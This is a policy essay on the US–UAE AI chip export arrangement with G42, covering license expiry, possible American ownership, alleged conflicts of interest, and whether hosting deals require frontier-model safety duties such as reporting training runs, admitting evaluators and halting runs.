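G42 and Core42 can receive chips without a license until 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. What they must do to keep this right is unclear. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that the two companies must become US companies by that date or apply again. The binding text provides only that their approval expires "absent subsequent notice by BIS". On a literal reading, they would need a notice from BIS even if they became US companies.

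BIS also didn't define "US company". The phrase could mean a company registered in Delaware, one headquartered in the United States, or one with mostly American owners. Just Security reports that Emirati officials have promised a G42 "mostly owned by U.S. investors", which fits the third meaning.

If the companies apply again instead, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, so they would need to apply by about 7 March to be sure of an answer in time. If they lose their approval, they go back to ordinary licenses, which can take months to obtain, according to The Jerusalem Post. The approval covers the receipt of chips, so its expiry wouldn't by itself require G42 to switch off chips it already has. G42 could reduce the effect of losing approval by ordering early. The rule sets no limit on quantity, although Nvidia would have to supply the chips and G42 would need buildings and power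 for them.

G42 has looked at changing its ownership. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report on 15 July, five days after the upgrade, that the company was considering selling some shares to American investors. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that setting up a new company in the United States was another option. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that nobody had made a final decision, and a G42 representative declined to comment on confidential discussions. G42 doesn't appear to have announced a sale since.

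A sale would give Washington more legal power over G42. American officials could give orders to the parent company, and American courts could punish its executives for ignoring them. But the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, along with most of the staff, and the Emirati state would still control the land and electricity. Depending on the terms, American investors could buy 51 percent of the shares while the current owners kept most of the votes on the board. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already own parts of G42, but Washington evidently doesn't consider that enough.

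American ownership could also remove the deadline. BIS set no expiry date for the eight American companies on its list, and TNW calls ownership "the only structure that does not need renewing". If BIS gave an American-owned G42 the same terms, it would gain jurisdiction over the company but lose a scheduled chance to demand something from it.

### Whether Washington got enough in return

TNW's account of these events suggests that the United States has kept its bargaining power. G42 gave up Chinese equipment, then offered to let Americans monitor its clusters, and now may sell control of itself. The UAE also promised $1.4 trillion of investment. G42 still has only a permission that lasts less than nine months. In past offset deals, buyers lost their influence when they paid in full and then waited for the seller to deliver. Washington has avoided that mistake so far because it can still refuse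 to supply the next chips. A company planning a campus for 1.75 million chips can't easily finance it on a permission that may run out in April, so it has a strong reason to keep making concessions.

Just Security's July 2026 article draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that Washington gave away control over compute, possibly one of its most valuable geopolitical assets, and asked for very little in return. According to the article, the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. With the old license conditions gone, American officials have less information and less legal authority to protect model weights in the Gulf. The article predicts that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will ask for the same treatment, and that Washington will find it harder to refuse them or to demand much in return.

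Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, argued that the decision worsens an already severe chip shortage and slows AI development in the United States, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). BIS wrote that the UAE would get its chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but the rule contains no test of this. An exporter selling H200s to China, by contrast, has to show that American orders won't suffer.

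Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected the criticism, calling some of the commentary inaccurate and arguing that the upgrade would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). At a dinner in Washington a month before the upgrade, he had stressed the need for a "verified" and trusted control regime, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. G42 also promised to keep "rigorous safeguards".

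The companies have a point about the commentary. Many reports overlooked the list of approved recipients, which the law firm Steptoe (2026) explains in its advice to exporters. The November rule has also restored limits on Chinese remote access, which Just Security reasonably thought had gone. CSIS researchers toured a G42 data center and found nothing to contradict the company's claim that its security controls matched normal American commercial standards. They doubted whether such standards, in either country, would stop a determined foreign government. A company's promise to keep its safeguards is weaker than a license that requires them, because BIS can punish a breach of the license.

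TNW is more convincing about the period before July 2026, when American officials made specific demands, held back chips, and reportedly got results, first on Huawei and then on investment. For July, Just Security is more convincing because BIS rewarded the UAE for help it had already given in a war, and in doing so gave up its chance to attach conditions to each order. American ownership of G42 would be a substantial concession, but so far it is only a reported promise.

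The renewal decision should help settle the argument. If BIS renews G42's approval only after a real change of ownership, or makes the monitoring compulsory, the short approval will have been clever bargaining. If BIS renews it unchanged, G42 and every other host will learn that such deadlines are a formality.

### The Trump family's business with G42's chairman

The dispute over the upgrade is partly about whether Emirati money influenced it. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. According to Senate Banking Democrats, at least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, then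 joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive became its chief strategic adviser while still working for G42.

The Democrats list ten developments since then that benefited the UAE, including the plan for 500,000 chips a year and the November 2025 license. They write that these "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, but the list falls well short of proving one. Some items are weak evidence. The end of the AI Diffusion Rule helped dozens of countries, and the tenth item is G42's own announcement of its monitoring system. Humain also got the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, which is hard to explain by a payment from Abu Dhabi. Only the UAE received the July 2026 upgrade, which fits the suspicion better but fits the official explanation about the Iran war equally well.

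Democrats put the question to Helberg at the February hearing. He rejected its premise that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips. That is a fair answer to the charge that the investment bought the whole policy, but it doesn't address whether the investment affected the timing or the conditions. Helberg was also speaking five months before the upgrade. TNW, which reported the exchange, noted in September that no one involved had been found to have acted improperly.

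Even without a corrupt bargain, BIS could be less likely to punish G42 by taking it off its list, because the company's chairman is a business partner of the president's family. Another president might be more willing to do so, and according to the Just Security article, the July decision could be vulnerable if the leadership in Washington changes. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, almost two years after G42's approval is due to expire.

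## Whether the conditions reach frontier AI development

No published hosting deal, chip license or export rule now in force requires a developer to report a training run, test a model for dangerous capabilities, report a safety incident or stop work on request. The published terms cover investment, sites and customers, and leave developers to decide what to train.

### What the published terms require

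The table checks the main deals and rules for those four duties. "No" means only that the published terms contain no such duty.

| Deal or rule | Report training runs | Test models | Report safety incidents | Stop on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE agreement, May 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Licenses for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
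| Microsoft's contract with G42 | Unpublished | Red teaming, with no required result | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| G42's planned monitoring system | Possibly, through its logs | No | No | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Permission needed for some runs | No | No | BIS could refuse permission |
| BIS's 2026 rules on China, the UAE and remote access | No | No | No | No |

The unpublished documents could contain further conditions. The reports that Commerce required under the November 2025 licenses might cover large training runs, although officials presented the reporting as a security measure. Microsoft's contract is more likely to contain a real safety duty, but Washington can't enforce it.

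Only the AI Diffusion Rule attached a legal consequence to the size of a training run. BIS removed most of that rule in November 2026, including the export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster explains. The remote access rule that replaced it sets no limit on what customers outside the restricted countries may train.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The United States has published no similar arrangement with the UAE, a partner that will host American models.

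Developers in Abu Dhabi may still have such duties under other laws. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. It covers models according to how much computation was used to train them, wherever the chips are. The EU's AI Act requires tests and incident reports for the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market, including those from abroad. OpenAI would still have these duties if it trained models in Abu Dhabi. An Emirati company that sold only to customers in the Gulf, Africa and Asia could probably avoid both laws.

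American negotiators had no federal rule to extend to the UAE. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, four months before the agreement.

### A month on G42's first chips

Commerce's first license let G42 buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, a small part of the planned campus. Whether those chips matter for frontier development depends on how long they would take to complete a large training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations is a reasonable size to test because the AI Diffusion Rule and SB 53 both use that figure as their threshold.

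Nvidia uses the name "GB300" for a module with two AI processors and one general-purpose processor, but people often count each AI processor as a GB300. Just Security's estimate that 35,000 GB300s would fill a 100-megawatt data center fits the second meaning. A rack of 72 AI processors draws roughly 135 kilowatts, so 35,000 processors would draw about 66 megawatts, leaving a third of the power for cooling and other equipment. Under Nvidia's definition, 35,000 GB300s would contain 70,000 AI processors and need about 131 megawatts before any cooling.

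Each processor can do at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. In a large training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If developers get 40 percent of the maximum, which is a typical figure, each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the same rate as in the 30-day run described earlier, and a run of 10²⁶ takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (35,000 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2,860,000 seconds ≈ 33 days

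Other assumptions change the answer by weeks:

| What each GB300 is and does | Useful operations a second | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---:|---:|
| One processor, 16-bit, 25% of maximum | 0.6 × 10¹⁵ | 53 |
| One processor, 16-bit, 40% of maximum | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 33 |
| One processor, 8-bit, 30% of maximum | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 22 |
| Two processors, 16-bit, 40% of maximum | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 17 |

A run of this size is enough for a frontier model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong, this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have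 used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

G42's first license therefore covered enough chips to train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models about once a month. To match those models, G42 would also need algorithms, data and researchers as good as Anthropic's. Just Security doubts that G42 has the talent, and notes that most of the recent Gulf deals apply existing technology rather than develop frontier models. An American developer that rented the same chips would already have the talent.

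### What chip counts miss

The draft that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 applied its strictest terms only to installations of 200,000 chips or more. At the speed assumed above, 200,000 GB300s would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than six days. A developer that could wait three months would need only about 13,000, which would use less than 40 megawatts. The 200 megawatts of capacity that G42 had nearly finished in May 2026 could power five such runs at once.

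A tier that starts at 200,000 chips could still help identify companies able to stay at the frontier for years. Developers need far more compute than the final training run takes, because they also run experiments, abandon failed attempts and serve customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the tier would miss a company that built one dangerous model with fewer chips.

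Chip counts also become less informative as algorithms improve. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If a three-month run takes 13,000 GB300s today, the number needed for an equally capable model later is:

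13,000 × 2^(−months ÷ 8)

After two years this is about 1,600 chips. After two and a half years it falls below 1,000, the lowest threshold in the draft, and faster chips would make that happen sooner. Counting total processing performance instead of chips corrects for faster hardware but not for better algorithms.

Progress may also be faster than the eight-month figure implies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that algorithms produced much of the recent gain in capability, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

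Thresholds set in operations have the same problem. If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, its controls on model weights would have missed most of the 2026 Claude models. McCandlish said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most. With 35,000 GB300s, a developer could reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over three days, so a monthly report from the data center might arrive weeks after the run had finished.

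The LessWrong post draws a gloomier conclusion about international agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. That assumption fails if even fairly small clusters can use them dangerously. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on monitoring only the largest sites, including a hosting deal. However, a run that needs 13,000 chips is still hard to hide from the company that sells the chips or the utility that powers them.

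Developers have begun to suggest better measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who considered loss a much better guide than compute alone. Kaplan supports sharing the measure but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. For example, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful.

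Only the developer knows a model's loss, and neither an export officer nor G42 can work it out from outside. A hosting deal that tracked frontier development would therefore need the developer's cooperation as well as the data center owner's.

### Proposals for a safety clause

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues proposed that cloud providers act as checkpoints. A provider could secure its customers' models, keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. It wouldn't have to read their data, because it can often tell from information it mostly already has whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computation the job has used. A hosting deal could require the operator to notify officials when a training job passes 10²⁵ operations or, better, before a job of that size starts.

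In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, but it left office without finishing the rule. The rule would have covered G42 as a customer of Microsoft, but not G42's work on its own machines or OpenAI, which is American.

A checkpoint also fails if the provider and the developer are the same company. To address this, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each developer log all its work in chip-hours, with the type of job and the user, and that an independent auditor check the log. The developer would publish how much of its compute went to making models more capable and how much to other work, such as serving customers. Dean and Larsen estimate that extra safeguards could keep the error to about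 6 percent even if the developer had strong reasons to cheat.

Such an audit would have to include hosted sites. Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips in Texas and 50,000 in Abu Dhabi, and agrees to spend no more than 20 percent of its compute on more capable models. If the auditor checks only Texas, the company can use 40,000 chips there and all 50,000 in Abu Dhabi for those models, which is 36 percent of its total.

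CNAS's Egan proposes to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and to supply partners with "subfrontier" compute. This would make enforcement easier, because American or allied police could reach the machines. But a site big enough to serve millions of customers could also train a frontier model in a few weeks, so a deal would have to restrict training itself, not just the number of chips. The safeguards in Egan's recommendation on the UAE and Saudi Arabia are meant to stop the two countries from overtaking the United States in compute, and model safety is not Egan's main aim.

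Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* also proposes that Washington use its chips to get concessions, but these all concern China or investment, not how anyone trains or tests a model. For example, Gulf states might limit their funding of Chinese AI companies or replace Chinese cloud services in government. According to the article, TAMM, a government services platform in the UAE, relies on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud. The proposals still show what a usable condition looks like, since an outsider can find out whether TAMM has changed its cloud provider. A requirement that the operator report every training run above 10²⁵ operations would be similarly specific, unlike a pledge to "promote responsible AI."

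A same-rules clause would apply the supplier state's law on frontier AI to every hosted site. If American law required a test before training or a waiting period afterwards, a company in Abu Dhabi would have to comply, whether it was OpenAI, G42 or a tenant from India. The clause would stay current as the law changed, and the UAE could accept it without seeming less trusted than Texas. It would also need to require the operator to admit evaluators to the site and to disconnect a run when lawfully ordered. BIS could ask for these terms when G42's approval comes up for renewal in April 2027, though it would probably have to amend its July rule first.

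The clause is only as strong as the law it copies. Because there is no US federal law on dangerous training, the UAE could sign the clause without having to change anything.

### Would American law follow the chips?

That could change if Congress acts. In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei's more detailed November plan would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that senators are negotiating a draft that would create a duty of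 care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Overriding them could weaken SB 53 before anything better was in force.

Whether a rule on risky training would apply to OpenAI in Abu Dhabi depends on how Congress writes it. American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. An American citizen who had worked in Saudi Arabia for Aramco, then a Delaware company, accused it of discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that the federal law against job discrimination didn't protect Americans working abroad. Congress amended the law that year, and it now covers Americans who work abroad for American companies or for foreign companies that an American employer controls, unless compliance would break the local law.

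A law on AI training would need similar wording. If Congress didn't specify where the law applies, the government could argue that OpenAI had decided in San Francisco to train the model, and OpenAI could reply that the training took place in the UAE. A court might accept either argument. Congress would also have to include foreign subsidiaries, or a developer could avoid the law by putting its Abu Dhabi operations in an Emirati company. And it would have to decide what happens if Emirati law forbids something American law requires, such as giving an evaluator access to a government customer's records.

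Rules on releasing models are easier to apply. A developer that wants American customers has to obey American law when it sells to them, wherever it trained the model. But a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and Amodei's waiting period is meant for this stage. If the waiting period applied only to machines in the United States, a developer could spend those 60 to 90 days doing the same research in Abu Dhabi. It could complete another run of 10²⁶ operations on 35,000 GB300s in that time.

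Evaluators inside the company would partly solve this problem because they don't have to be near the chips. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. If OpenAI gave evaluators the same access in San Francisco, they could see a job running in Abu Dhabi as easily as one in Texas, but they still couldn't see what G42 did on its own machines.

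Neither Amodei's plan nor the letter focuses on hosted sites. Amodei wants "democratic governments and industry" to govern the pace of AI together. The UAE is a federation of monarchies with one of the world's largest planned AI campuses, so its role in his plan is unclear. A same-rules clause is one way to include it.

### Hosts' alternatives

A host that dislikes safety conditions could try to buy chips from China, but export controls on chipmaking tools limit Chinese production, as Lawfare's article points out. If each of the 3,000 chips in Huawei's planned Malaysian deployment were a third as fast as a GB300, the cluster would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

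This answer will get weaker over time. Compute needs are halving every eight months, so a training run started two years from now on the same 3,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in about five months. China is also investing heavily in chips, including close to $100 billion through one state fund, according to Egan. Washington would therefore find it easier to get safety conditions accepted now than in 2029.

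Gulf investors can also turn to European partners. MGX has increased its investment in a Paris data center that will serve the French developer Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing company. Just Security sees both as attempts to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. But investing in Europe doesn't avoid safety rules, because a European data center with Nvidia chips is still subject to American export law, and a developer that sells its models in Europe has to follow the AI Act.

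The burden a safety condition places on the host also matters. Giving up Chinese suppliers affects a host's trade and diplomacy. Giving notice of a few large training runs each year would be a very small burden, and a host that planned mainly to run models for customers might never have to give any. A power to stop a run is a heavier burden, since a tenant may hesitate to sign a lease if officials can interrupt its work. If the same power existed in Texas, though, the tenant could not avoid it by going there.

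### How much a clause would add

Most frontier developers outside China are American, so if Congress passed a law that covered them wherever they operate, a safety clause in the hosting deal would mostly duplicate that law. This is a convincing objection to treating hosting deals as the main way to govern frontier AI.

This argument is less convincing as a reason to leave safety out of the deals altogether. A US law might not cover an Emirati developer, and G42 now has access to enough chips to become one if it can hire the researchers. The law also couldn't make Emirati police let an evaluator into a building, or make the building's owner cut the power when a tenant ignored an American order. Only the host can promise those things, so a sensible clause could be short and deal mainly with them.

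A hosting deal could also impose conditions sooner than domestic law, since Congress may take years to pass a law and G42's approval expires in four months. But without a domestic rule to point to, officials would have to write one for the UAE, and Emirati negotiators could fairly ask why American data centers didn't have to follow it.

### Whether Washington wants a safety clause

Recent evidence suggests that the Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. In September 2026 the president and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic (Terry,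 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). The administration is unlikely to demand more from G42 than the self-policing it asks of American companies, especially while it is trying to sell American AI abroad.

But supporters of a safety clause can cite the accord. Amodei writes that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, so officials could ask for such steps at hosted sites without adopting a new policy. The administration has also shown that it will intervene in particular cases, as when it ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreign access to two models. And a hosting deal can outlast the government that signed it. If the UAE agreed now to follow whatever frontier law the United States later adopted, a future president could use the clause without reopening the deal.

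A harder problem is that US officials could call a rule a safety measure and use it to hold back a foreign competitor, for example by delaying G42's test results until an American company had released its own model. A host would have less reason to fear this if the same independent evaluators tested American and Emirati models against the same standards.

### The host's own risk

The people of the UAE would share the risks of a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi, but none of the published terms gives their government a say over which models American tenants train there. If a developer lost control of a model or thieves copied its weights, Emirati hospitals and banks could be among the victims. The campus is also a military target, and Iran may have more reason to attack it if developers use it to train frontier models instead of serving customers.

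Under a fairer clause, both governments would receive incident reports and safety test summaries, and either could ask for a halt. This would probably also work better, because the host controls the power supply and is more likely to act quickly on a warning if its own experts understand the danger. American developers would object that a foreign government might use test results to learn trade secrets, or threaten a halt to win concessions in another dispute. The clause could limit the first risk by keeping weights and training methods out of the reports. To limit the second, it could require the government that asked for a halt to give its reasons to an independent evaluator within a few days, and let the run resume if the evaluator found no danger.
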